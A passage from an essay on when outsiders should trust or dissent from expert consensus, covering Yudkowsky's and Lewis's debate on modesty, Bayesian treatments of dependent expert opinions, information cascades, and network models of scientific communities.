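Yudkowsky's other main example is closer to original work. His wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns every winter. A standard lightbox had not helped, but spending the winter in Chile had. Yudkowsky reasoned that if sunlight worked and a small lamp did not, she might need much more light.

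Yudkowsky searched the internet for anyone who had tried this and found nothing. He estimated that the idea could help about 3 percent of Americans if it worked, so a modest person might have concluded that researchers would already have tested it and that it must have some hidden flaw. Yudkowsky thought that researchers had little incentive to try odd ideas, so he took the lack of results as only weak evidence against the idea. For about $600, he hung up 130 bright LED bulbs, half in the living room and half in her bedroom. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter but improved only partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights.

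His distrust of experts and markets was selective. He first ordered the cheapest bulbs from Hong Kong, in case American shops were overcharging. They were dim, with poor colour, so he paid the American price for the next batch. Later he spent $6 on a used academic book about the disorder to check whether his search had missed something, and found no mention of the idea there either. Other people had thought of it, though. One reader said he had suggested very bright lights on an internet forum five years earlier, and another pointed to an online account by someone who had tried them.

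The result is weak evidence about the treatment, since it comes from one patient who knew what she was receiving, and depression often improves for other reasons. Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably. But someone who gave the bulbs only a 10 percent chance of working could still reasonably have spent $600 on them when the alternative was several months a year in South America. Lewis's kind of modesty allows people to pursue an idea in this way without believing it. Yudkowsky complains that in practice many people would never have tried the bulbs, because they would have assumed that any treatment worth trying was already standard.

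### The rule behind modesty

Yudkowsky also tries to show that modesty is wrong in principle. He suspects that modest people rely on a rule they seldom state. As he formulates it, a person takes a broad description that fits them and many others, such as "thinks their way of reasoning is better than average", and must assume they are wrong as often as the people who fit it. They may not allow for anything that sets them apart, because most of the others also think they are different. Under this rule, someone who reasons from probability theory has to expect the same error rate as someone who relies on scripture.

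He first objects that the rule throws away evidence. Probability theory requires people to use everything they know. Someone who has studied common errors of reasoning and practised avoiding them should estimate how reliable people with that training are, rather than people in general.

Yudkowsky then draws out some absurd consequences of the rule. Suppose that a third of the people who believe they are awake at any moment are dreaming. Under the rule, everyone who feels awake should think there is a one in three chance that they are asleep. A superintelligent AI system would have to conclude that it was probably a psychiatric patient, because many such patients have believed themselves to be far more intelligent than any human. When Yudkowsky asked one defender of modesty why he did not believe in God, as most people do, the man said "just no". Yudkowsky replied that if the man could make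 an exception there, others could make exceptions elsewhere.

The usual defence of modesty is that a crank could give the same reasons for ignoring the experts. Yudkowsky answers that cranks can misuse any advice, and compares this to a saying among programmers that no language makes it hard to write bad code. So he thinks advice should be judged by how well it serves people who reason carefully.

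The dreaming example works because a waking person has much evidence that a dreamer lacks. A dissenter's supposed difference is evidence only if it is more common among dissenters who are right than among those who are wrong. Feeling certain is probably about as common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change our estimate of whether the dissenter is right. A record of successful predictions is more common among those who are right. Knowing about cognitive biases would also count, but only if people who know about them have been right more often.

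Lewis gives more weight to people with better knowledge and judgement, so he does not follow the rule in this extreme form. He puts the probability that God exists at about 10 percent, well below what a poll of humanity would suggest, because better-informed people tend to be atheists, though some very able people believe. Yudkowsky's objection still has some force, because somebody has to decide who counts as well informed, and a religious believer might choose the clergy.

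Yudkowsky advises spending most of one's thinking time on the subject itself. Someone who thinks more about their own competence than about Japanese interest rates will learn little about Japan. Less time should go to assessing, by the same standards, how reliable the authorities and one's own judgement have been. A review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), argues that Yudkowsky relies too much on theory and too little on the record of similar cases. It concludes that he has not shown modesty to be harmful in general, but has given useful clues about where it is harmful.

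### The exchange between Lewis and Bensinger

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated Lewis in the comments on Lewis's essay. Bensinger thought that the two sides agreed about how ideal reasoners should behave but disagreed about facts: how often important institutions fail in ways that outsiders can see, how well people can judge their own reliability, and whether overconfidence does more damage than underconfidence. He added that Yudkowsky and his circle had a very strong record, which he took as evidence against modesty.

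Lewis replied that the case against modesty needs two claims. The first is that many groups of experts are bad enough at finding the truth that a sensible outsider can do better. The second is that outsiders can reliably tell which groups these are. If they can't, they will also disagree with experts who are right.

Lewis thought the record counted against Yudkowsky. He credited the rationalist community, which had formed around Yudkowsky's writings on reasoning, with one big win, on AI, and little else. He called the book's two main examples weak, since the argument about Japan came from a recognised authority and the light therapy had been tried on one person. He also said specialists were usually unimpressed by the community's answers to questions about God, free will, animal consciousness and quantum mechanics, even when they shared its conclusions. Another participant said this did not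 match their experience talking to physicists.

Bensinger answered that good ideas can take decades to spread from one field to another, so specialists may reject an argument because they do not yet know the ideas behind it. His example was decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which he thought Yudkowsky and the researcher Wei Dai had made big advances. Lewis said that several academic decision theorists had seen this work and that their reactions ranged from lukewarm to scathing. Bensinger replied that two newer papers explained it much better. The specialists' reaction is some evidence against the work, but they may have been reacting partly to how badly the early versions were written.

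The researcher Carl Shulman took a position between the two. He credited Yudkowsky with striking successes but thought he overestimated how often institutions and fields are dysfunctional. He wanted Yudkowsky to check more carefully for good reasons behind their views, and thought he had done so enough on quantum mechanics but not on nutrition. Shulman also argued that deciding who counts as a peer on a question often requires studying the question itself, which makes it hard to defer without using one's own judgement.

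Modesty gives even less guidance when there is no obvious group of experts. Yudkowsky describes a disagreement with his colleague Anna Salamon about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they can't recover. He wanted to write a careful script, while she wanted to improvise a lesson and see what happened. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed. Yudkowsky argues that modesty would not have helped, because there was no majority to defer to and he had the better reputation as a teacher of rationality. The failure did make him more hesitant to disagree with Salamon.

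One reader objected that an experienced teacher should have been consulted. Another asked which experts would have been right to ask. Schoolteachers know how to teach, but the psychologists who study errors of reasoning say they know little about how to correct them. Lewis accepts that some questions have no experts. He suggests imagining many equally sensible people studying the question and asking whether they would agree with one's answer. This may reduce overconfidence, but the imagined people know only what the person imagining them knows.

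### What would settle the dispute

Lewis and Bensinger both argued mainly from selected examples, and someone who often disagrees with experts will have some successes to point to even if their judgement is poor. A reader of Yudkowsky's book offered the analogy that a few people have survived car crashes because they were not wearing a seat belt, but that is no reason to stop wearing one.

A complete list of an outsider's disagreements with experts would be much better evidence than a selection of successes. Suppose an outsider rejects the majority view 30 times, with 80 percent confidence each time, and is right six times. Those six successes could fill a persuasive book. Across all 30, the average squared error of the outsider's forecasts is 0.52. It would have been 0.20 for someone who was always certain that the majority was right, and 0.16 for someone who gave each dissent a 20 percent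 chance.

The outsider would have to record each disagreement before anyone knew the answer, with a probability and a judgement of whether the field tends to fail. If the dissents proved right more often in the fields marked as failing, that would support the claim that outsiders can tell which experts to distrust. If they proved right equally often in all fields, the theory of why fields fail would be little help in deciding when to dissent. *Living in an Inadequate World* advises readers to bet real money on everything, and anyone who did so and published every result would produce much of this record. Yudkowsky has made a handful of public bets, and lost some of them, but that is too few for this test.

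Some disputes may never make it onto such a list. Nobody knows, for example, when or whether philosophers will settle what consciousness is. For such disputes, Stafforini, who also proposed the bet on a single expert's reaction, suggested showing the outsider's argument to a representative sample of the relevant experts to see whether they change their minds. If they did, both sides should be impressed. If they did not, Lewis would count it against the outsider, while Yudkowsky could reply that experts in a failing field have little reason to change their minds.

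## The case for judging a consensus by how it was formed

Lewis counts experts, and Yudkowsky examines their incentives. Onlookers can also ask how the experts came to agree. Nineteen engineers who each took their own rock samples provide much better evidence about a dam than nineteen who read the same memo, but a head count is the same in both cases.

### The novice and the two experts

Goldman considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other, as jurors often do. A scientist can judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's answers with her own, but the novice has no answers of her own that she trusts. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use instead: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, the two experts' credentials and how other experts rate them, signs of bias, and track records.

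A layperson usually cannot tell whether the technical premises of an argument are true, but she can watch how the debate goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. Quick, fluent replies are a weaker sign, since a well-coached witness can also give them.

Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the reports sponsored by nonprofits and 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that runs through a whole discipline is much harder for a novice to spot, because the colleagues who vouch for an expert share it.

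Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000 only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. People who repeatedly get such questions right must know something that others don't, and they can vouch for their students and colleagues. But a juror cannot check a witness's record. In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computational model to argue that even perfect access to records may not be enough. Under plausible conditions, people in the model who choose whom to believe by track record make the community less accurate and fail to find the real experts.

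### What a second opinion adds

Goldman's best-known argument is about the number of experts on each side. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each follower is just as reliable as the guru.

Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show why. Suppose that Xavier believes a claim H, and Yvonne then agrees with him. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

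[P(X given H) / P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) / P(Y given X and not-H)],

where X means that Xavier believes the claim and Y means that Yvonne does. The first fraction is the evidence from Xavier alone, and the second is what Yvonne adds. If she always copies him, the second fraction is 1/1, so she adds nothing. If she copies him 80 percent of the time, whether or not he is right, it is 0.8/0.8, and she still adds nothing. Her agreement counts only if she is more likely to agree with him when he is right than when he is wrong. That could be because she ran her own experiment, or because she heard his reasons, thought of objections he had missed and found that they failed.

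Suppose nine experts disagree with a tenth, each is right 60 percent of the time, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all ten judged independently, the arithmetic used for the engineers at the dam gives odds of 1.5^8, or about 26 to 1, in favour of the majority. If the nine copied a single source that is also right 60 percent of the time, the odds are even. If they belong to three groups of three, and each group copied its own source, the odds are 1.5^2, or 2.25 to 1.

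A small group's opinion can outweigh a larger group's. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not tell a novice to side with the creationists, partly because he assumes they depend more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should treat experts as independent unless they have evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, as alignment researchers would be if they had learned the subject from the same few writers. But a novice should not assume that experts merely copy one another, since scientists often have reason to criticise each other's work.

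### When a dependent opinion still counts

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people often use their own judgement when they rely on somebody else's opinion. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates her objection with a logic exam on which Chad copies from Beth. If Chad checks Beth's reasoning before he copies it, his agreement is evidence that she made no obvious mistake. If he only checks that she is generally good at logic, his decision to copy her is still evidence that she is.

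Barnett accepts both points but defends the principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing. He counts Chad's opinion as completely dependent on Beth's only if an onlooker could have predicted his answer with certainty from hers, so if Chad might have corrected her, his opinion was not completely dependent. If the onlooker already knows that Chad thinks highly of Beth and always copies such people, Chad's answer adds nothing, and it would make no difference if he were ill on the day of the exam.

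The value of Chad's agreement depends on how he reached his answer. Suppose Beth is right on five problems out of six, and an onlooker has no other evidence about the answer.

| How Chad reaches his answer | Chance that an answer they share is right |
|---|---|
| He copies Beth blindly | 83% |
| He copies Beth but catches half her mistakes | 91% |
| He works independently and is as reliable as Beth | 96% |
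| He is as reliable as Beth, and they never get the same problem wrong | 100% |

In the last case, agreement is even stronger evidence than it would be between independent judges. That case is extreme, but a milder version may be common, because two specialists with complementary skills seldom make the same mistake.

People's judgments can also be completely dependent even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chick's sex from the way it struts, while Dawn judges it from the way it moves its head. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If everyone else says the chick is male and Dawn says it is female, it is equally likely to be either. People do make mistakes when they apply real methods, and a large number of users helps rule out those individual slips, but it cannot correct a fault in the method. Before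 siding with a large majority against a lone dissenter, an onlooker should ask how many different methods the majority used.

Agreement among more independent experts is not always better evidence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, criticises the philosopher Finnur Dellsén's attempted proof that it is. The proof compares a more independent group with a less independent one and assumes both are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true. Since dependent experts agree more often overall, they must then agree more often on false claims. But if the groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim, the result reverses. Suppose each group has a 10 percent chance of agreeing on a false claim, while the dependent group has a 60 percent chance of agreeing on a true one and the independent group has a 40 percent chance. Agreement in the dependent group is then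 six times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, compared with four times in the independent group.

This could happen if experts who talk to each other can together rule out mistakes that none could rule out alone. Wright thinks independence is valuable because it exposes a claim to more kinds of criticism. Ten identical experts who think for themselves offer no more kinds of criticism than one expert who checks the same evidence ten times.

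### How many opinions a panel is worth

Most real panels fall between complete independence and complete copying. When experts give numerical estimates, a simple formula shows how much their shared errors matter. Let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n experts are equally reliable and nobody knows which way they tend to err, the average of their estimates is as accurate as the average of

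n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates.

To derive this, let s² be the average squared error of one expert. Squaring the sum of n errors gives n squared errors, which each average s², and n(n − 1) products of two different experts' errors, which each average r × s². Dividing the total by n² gives the average squared error of the panel's mean, s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The mean of m independent estimates has an average squared error of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

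If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.2, a panel of 100 experts is worth 100/20.8, or about 4.8 independent experts. A panel of ten is already worth about 3.6, and no panel of such experts, however large, can be worth more than 5. If the panel of ten added one equally reliable expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs, and gave her estimate the right weight, it would be worth about 4.6, nearly as much as if it had added ninety more experts of the original kind.

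Finding r is difficult. In a field with many past forecasts, people can calculate it from the errors in those forecasts. Where nobody yet knows who was right, they have to guess it from how much the experts' data, methods and training overlap.

### Information cascades

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gives a qualified defence of deciding by how many experts hold each view. But he also uses economic research on information cascades to show what is right about the principle. In a cascade, people sensibly ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this happens.

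Suppose several laboratories decide in turn whether to adopt a new technique, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each laboratory runs a private test that is right 60 percent of the time. Each can also see what the earlier laboratories decided, but not their test results.

1. The first laboratory has only its own test, so it adopts the technique if the result is favourable.
2. The second sees the first adopt and infers that its test was favourable. If its own test was favourable too, it adopts. If not, the two results cancel and it tosses a coin.
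3. The third sees that both have adopted. Even if its own test was unfavourable, it should adopt as well, because the first laboratory's result cancels its own and the second was more likely to adopt after a favourable test.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted whatever its test showed, so the third's decision tells it nothing. It is in the same position as the third and also adopts, as does every laboratory after it.

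If the first two laboratories both reject the technique, everyone after them rejects it for the same reasons. If they make different choices, the third decides as if it were the first.

When the technique is good, the chance that the first two laboratories both adopt it is 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percent. The chance that both reject it is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent. In the remaining 24 percent of cases, the process starts again with the next pair. The laboratories therefore reach the right answer 48/76 of the time, or about 63 percent, which is hardly better than a single test. A majority vote among 101 laboratories that each reported its own result would be right about 98 percent of the time.

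A cascade is also fragile. However many laboratories have adopted the technique, their decisions give odds of only 12 to 7 in its favour. If one of them publishes an unfavourable result that it disregarded when adopting the technique, the odds fall to 8 to 7. The next laboratory to get an unfavourable result should then reject the technique, even if a hundred others have adopted it. A lone dissenter can therefore help a field greatly by publishing evidence, but much less by merely stating disagreement.

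Scientists usually publish their evidence as well as their conclusions, so pure cascades should be rarer in open research than in this model. But something similar seems to have happened in France in the early 1900s, when the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation he called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing the rays, which do not exist. Dellsén suggests in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that they did so because of Blondlot's authority.

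### Reporting impressions

As happened with Ana, Ben and Carla, a group can also count an opinion twice even if nobody ignores their own evidence. This can happen when just one person defers before reporting. If three equally reliable colleagues have impressions of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4, the average is 0.53. It rises to 0.6 if one of the two at 0.4 first averages her impression with the 0.8. The person at 0.8 then has half of the total weight, the colleague who deferred has a sixth, and the third colleague has a third.

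An onlooker who knew exactly who had deferred to whom could correct for the deference, but it is easier to ask for impressions directly. Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, compares this to asking a doctor for a second opinion. The patient wants the second doctor to set aside the first diagnosis and say what the symptoms and test results suggest, even if the second doctor believes the first is probably right.

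### When knowledge explains a consensus

Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that a consensus is good evidence when the best explanation for it is that the experts know the answer. Other explanations are that they were lucky, that something systematically misled them, or that they had some other reason to present a united front. As an example of the last, Miller cites research on a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on atomic radiation. The geneticists who wrote it hid major disagreements about safe doses because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and that the public would cope badly with uncertainty.

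Counting the different groups that agree is not enough to rule out such explanations. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker proposed trusting a consensus if it is large, uncoerced and shared by groups with no common bias. Miller replies that different biases can lead people to the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, for example, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An influential paper had apparently refuted the theory that bacteria caused them, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little interest in a theory that would replace long-term treatment with a single course of antibiotics.

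Miller proposes three conditions that a consensus should meet, each of which is a matter of degree.

- **Shared standards.** The experts must use the same basic concepts and standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Delegates to the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo may have failed this test, because they could interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" in different ways. Physicists who interpret quantum mechanics differently pass it for the theory's predictions, since they all use the same mathematics.
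- **Converging evidence.** Several kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion, and the experts must not be ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
- **Social diversity.** People with different backgrounds and interests must share the conclusion.

Miller defends the need for diversity by imagining a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Surveys of patients show no link, and chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in the open air. But tobacco companies supported all of the studies, and their influence may explain why the evidence appears to converge. An outsider could trust the conclusion only if researchers without such ties also reached it.

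These conditions give outsiders better questions to ask than how many experts agree. But a dissenter who accuses the field of ignoring evidence is disputing that the evidence converges, and outsiders may be unable to judge who is right. It is also hard to say how much diversity is enough. Miller argues that a diverse group protects against biases nobody has thought of, but it is difficult to check whether a group is diverse in the ways that matter.

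### Unanimity and holdouts

Dellsén argues that laypeople should often be more confident in a theory if a few experts reject it than if none do, because complete agreement may be a sign of groupthink. He uses "groupthink" to mean that once a majority had formed, nearly everyone else adopted its opinion without examining the evidence.

In Dellsén's example, a layperson knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory and wonders about the other 49. She thinks there is a 1 percent chance of groupthink. If there is no groupthink, each of the 49 judges independently and has a 90 percent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 percent chance if it is false. With Dellsén's probabilities, the theory is best supported when 95 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

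The reason is that 49 fallible people will seldom all agree if they judge independently. Even if the theory is true, the chance that they all accept it is 0.9^49, or about 0.6 percent. Suppose groupthink, when it occurs, produces unanimity half the time. The chance of groupthink followed by unanimity is then 0.5 percent, whether or not the theory is true, so unanimity favours the theory by only about 2 to 1. By contrast, if the theory is true and the experts judge independently, the chance that exactly 95 accept it is about 18 percent. If groupthink produces that result one time in a hundred, 95 acceptances favour the theory by about 1,800 to 1.

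These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. If experts almost never make mistakes on a question, they should all agree, and Dellsén exempts settled matters such as the rough shape of the Earth. His argument applies better to human-caused climate change. In a 2013 analysis, 97.1 percent of the research abstracts that took a position on whether humans are causing global warming endorsed the view that they are.

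Holdouts can therefore be a reason to trust the majority more, even though the holdouts are probably wrong. Psychologists have found that people conform much less to a group once anyone in it dissents, so even a mistaken dissenter can make it easier for colleagues to say what they think.

### The surprisingly popular answer

All of these methods require an onlooker to know something about how the experts formed their opinions. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to get some of this information from the experts themselves. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose a different one.

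One of their questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose that 65 percent of a group say yes and predict on average that 85 percent of people will agree with them. The other 35 percent know about Harrisburg, but they know that many people don't, so they predict that 70 percent will say yes. The average prediction across the whole group is about 80 percent. Since only 65 percent say yes, "no" is the surprisingly popular answer.

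The method should work because people, on average, will underestimate how many others give the right answer. Let a be the share of people who would say no if no were the right answer, and b the smaller share who would say no if it were wrong. People who are unsure of the answer will predict a share between a and b. If no is right, the actual share is a, which is higher than any of their predictions. People who are certain of the right answer will predict a, so the average prediction will be below a as long as anyone has doubts.

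Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgements of whether skin lesions were malignant, and estimates of artwork prices. It made about 21 percent fewer errors than simple majority voting. It also did better than methods that gave more weight to confident people. Those methods often fail because people who wrongly choose Philadelphia can be as confident as people who answer correctly.

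The argument assumes that people understand how opinions would be distributed if each answer were true, and that someone in the group has relevant knowledge. People who want a particular answer to win could cheat by predicting that few others will choose it.

The method is least useful when there is only one dissenter. If one of the twenty engineers at the dam rejects the majority view, his answer gets 5 percent of the vote. It is surprisingly popular if the engineers predicted, on average, that it would get 3 percent, but a single crank would produce the same result. And if he has been arguing his case for months, everyone will predict 5 percent, so his answer can't be surprisingly popular even if he is right.

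## The case for supporting dissenting research without believing it

Someone who concludes that a dissenter is probably wrong still has to decide whether anybody should work on the dissenter's idea. Lewis allows a modest researcher to work on a theory she expects to fail, but he does not say how many researchers a field should devote to such work or what would persuade them to do it.

### Dividing the work

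In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a community of chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can examine X-ray photographs of it, or guess at structures and build models. Everyone agrees that the photographs are more promising, so everyone uses them. But only model-building can reveal this molecule's structure, so the chemists never find it.

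Their mistake was to ignore diminishing returns. In one version of Kitcher's model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited workers and k sets how quickly the probability approaches p as workers are added. Suppose there are 20 chemists, and p is 0.6 for using photographs and 0.3 for building models. Suppose also that k is 0.2 for both methods and that at most one of them can work. If all 20 chemists use photographs, they have a 59 percent chance of success. The twentieth chemist adds about 0.2 percentage points to that chance, but would add 5.4 points by being the first to build models instead.

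The best division is the one where moving another person either way would gain nothing. For N chemists, the number who should use the better method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ and p₂ are the prospects of the better and the worse method. This gives 11.7, so twelve chemists should use photographs and eight should build models. Their chance of success is then 78.5 percent, although all eight model-builders may think that their own method will probably fail.

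With these figures, it is worth assigning one of the 20 chemists even to a method with a 2 percent chance of working. But the result depends on k. If each extra chemist made a tenth as much difference, the work on the photographs would still benefit from all 20, and nobody should build models unless that method had more than about a 40 percent chance of working. A field can therefore support more long shots when it has more people than its main approach can use.

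Kitcher doubts that researchers who care only about finding the truth themselves would divide up this way, since each would choose the better method. But ambition can lead them to divide. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. If all 20 chemists use photographs, each has a 2.9 percent chance of winning. The first to switch to model-building has a 5.4 percent chance, so somebody switches. The switching stops when five people are building models, which gives the community a 76 percent chance of success.

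A lone dissenter may not be able to start this process if a method needs several people before it produces anything. Kitcher considers returns that rise slowly, then quickly, then level off as more people join. If each method needs eight chemists to reach its full prospects, a single chemist who leaves the photographs has only a 1.3 percent chance of winning, compared with 3 percent for staying, so nobody leaves. If the head of a laboratory moves with three colleagues, each of the four has a 3.75 percent chance. In such a field, a grant that pays for a small team may accomplish much more than one that pays for a single dissenter.

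These scientists know how many colleagues are using each method and how likely each method is to work. The philosophers Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticised such assumptions, and Weisberg's *Division of Cognitive Labor* reports that slightly weakening two of them leads to qualitatively different behaviour. This is a serious problem for the claim that prizes will produce nearly the right division of labour. It is less of a problem for the argument from diminishing returns, because a funder could act on that argument with only rough estimates.

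### When sharing results does harm

Researchers may also stay divided because they have seen different results. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), illustrates this with four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that could be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, and each works on the treatment they prefer. The new treatment is in fact better, but the two researchers who test it both get results that count slightly against it, each with a likelihood ratio of two to three.

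If all four see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's confidence falls to 46 percent. They all then work on the old treatment and learn nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such misleading results is 16 percent. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have been about 56 percent confident and run another test.

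Unlike the laboratories in an information cascade, Zollman's researchers share all their evidence, and they still abandon the better treatment.

The economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal devised the general model in 1998. Agents repeatedly choose between a known action, which succeeds half the time, and a new one. In Zollman's simulations, the new action succeeds 50.1 percent of the time, but the agents know only that its rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 percent. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence that the new action is better. In each round, agents try the action they prefer 1,000 times, then use Bayes' rule to update their confidence based on their own results and those of the agents they are connected to. A run ends when every agent has given up on the new action or every agent is more than 99.99 percent sure that it is better.

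Zollman compared a ring, in which each agent sees the results of two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. The ring was slower but found the better action more often. He then tested every possible network of three to six agents, and the same trade-off largely held. In a sparse network, a run of bad luck discourages only a few agents, and the others keep testing.

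*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model under a much wider range of conditions. With ten agents, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the new action succeeded 51 percent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 percent. It also shrank when there were more agents or they collected more data in each round. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent, but the complete network averaged 20 rounds and the ring 1,977.

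Less communication helps only when a small group with little data is comparing two nearly equal options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies. A field can share everything if some members stubbornly keep testing an unpopular option, or if it requires a minimum amount of data before anyone drops a theory. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares several such remedies and finds that gains in accuracy often take a lot of resources. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) adds that whatever keeps researchers divided can also delay their agreement on a theory that works.

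In the review *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) accepts that diversity matters mainly for hard problems. The review cites several experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better when members saw less of one another's work. Zollman also points out that a person who tries an option that is probably worse bears the likely loss, while the whole group benefits if the option turns out to be better. People may therefore explore too little on their own, which is a reason for a community to fund exploration.

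Real examples of a field going wrong because its members shared too much are harder to find. Zollman's example was a 1954 study by the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer, which found no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people and seemed to refute the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. The theory had apparently lost nearly all its supporters before Palmer published, so his result can hardly have driven them away. Radomski and colleagues argue that other examples may be hard to find, because a widely read mistake has more readers who might notice it.

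### Pressure to conform

In the models so far, everyone does what they believe is best. The experience of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis suggests that this assumption is too generous. In 1846 he took a post at a maternity clinic in Vienna where student doctors delivered the babies. About 10 percent of the mothers died of childbed fever, compared with 3 to 4 percent at the clinic next door, where trainee midwives did the work. Even women who gave birth in the street on the way to the doctors' clinic were less likely to die.

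In 1847 a colleague of Ignaz Semmelweis was cut during an autopsy and died of an illness similar to childbed fever. Semmelweis guessed that medical students were carrying "cadaverous particles" from corpses to patients, and he made them wash their hands. Deaths in his clinic fell sharply. But other doctors took offence at the suggestion that their hands were dirty, found his theory far-fetched and rejected the practice. They could have tried washing their hands with little effort while still thinking his theory was wrong.

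Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, use this case to motivate a version of the Bala–Goyal model in which agents also want to act like their neighbours. An agent scores each action by adding its expected success rate to k × (a − b), where a is the number of neighbours taking that action, b the number taking the other, and k the strength of the wish to conform. Suppose a doctor correctly believes that a new practice works 55 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, but all five of her neighbours use the old one. If k is 0.01, the new practice scores 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 and the old one scores 0.50 + 0.05 = 0.55, so she sticks with the old practice and produces no evidence that might persuade her neighbours.

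In simulations with ten agents in random networks, and the same success rates of 50 and 55 percent, all the agents ended up taking the better action 96 percent of the time when there was almost no conformity (k = 0.0005). When k was 0.1, they did so only 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Conformity did more harm when agents had more actions to choose from, and less when the better action was much better.

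Communication now matters for a different reason, because the people who see an agent's results are also the people the agent wants to please. With strong conformity, a ring settled on the better action 87 percent of the time. A wheel, which is a ring with one extra agent connected to everyone, did so only 57 percent of the time. The agent at the centre had the most influence and faced the most pressure to conform. Researchers who want a dissenting idea tested may therefore do better to protect its testers from colleagues' disapproval than to restrict who sees the results.

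Weatherall and O'Connor tried many variations, and conformity did harm in nearly all of them, but they do not claim to have explained what happened to Semmelweis. His colleagues may have been so sure he was wrong that even his figures did not convince them, or they may have thought him a quack and distrusted the figures. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that if agents give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs are far from their own, a community can split permanently into two camps, even though everyone reports their results honestly and wants the same thing. O'Connor and Weatherall think this resembles the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics, in which each side discounts the other's studies.

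### Agents who consider several theories

Most of these models reduce a theory to an action that works more or less often. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, November 2026) describes agents with richer beliefs. A "pluralist" agent keeps two rival theories in mind, along with each theory's predictions and the probability that it is right. A "monist" agent has only one set of predictions, which it adjusts as evidence comes in.

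The example is a simplified version of the eighteenth-century dispute over combustion. One theory held that burning objects lose mass by releasing a substance called phlogiston, and the other that they gain mass by taking up oxygen. In one simulation, 24 pluralist agents first saw evidence of lost mass and came to favour phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence began to show a gain, but only four agents could see it clearly. When agents shared how strongly they favoured each theory, the other twenty switched almost completely to oxygen. When they shared only what each theory predicted, or nothing at all, the twenty moved much more slowly and had not fully switched after 600 rounds.

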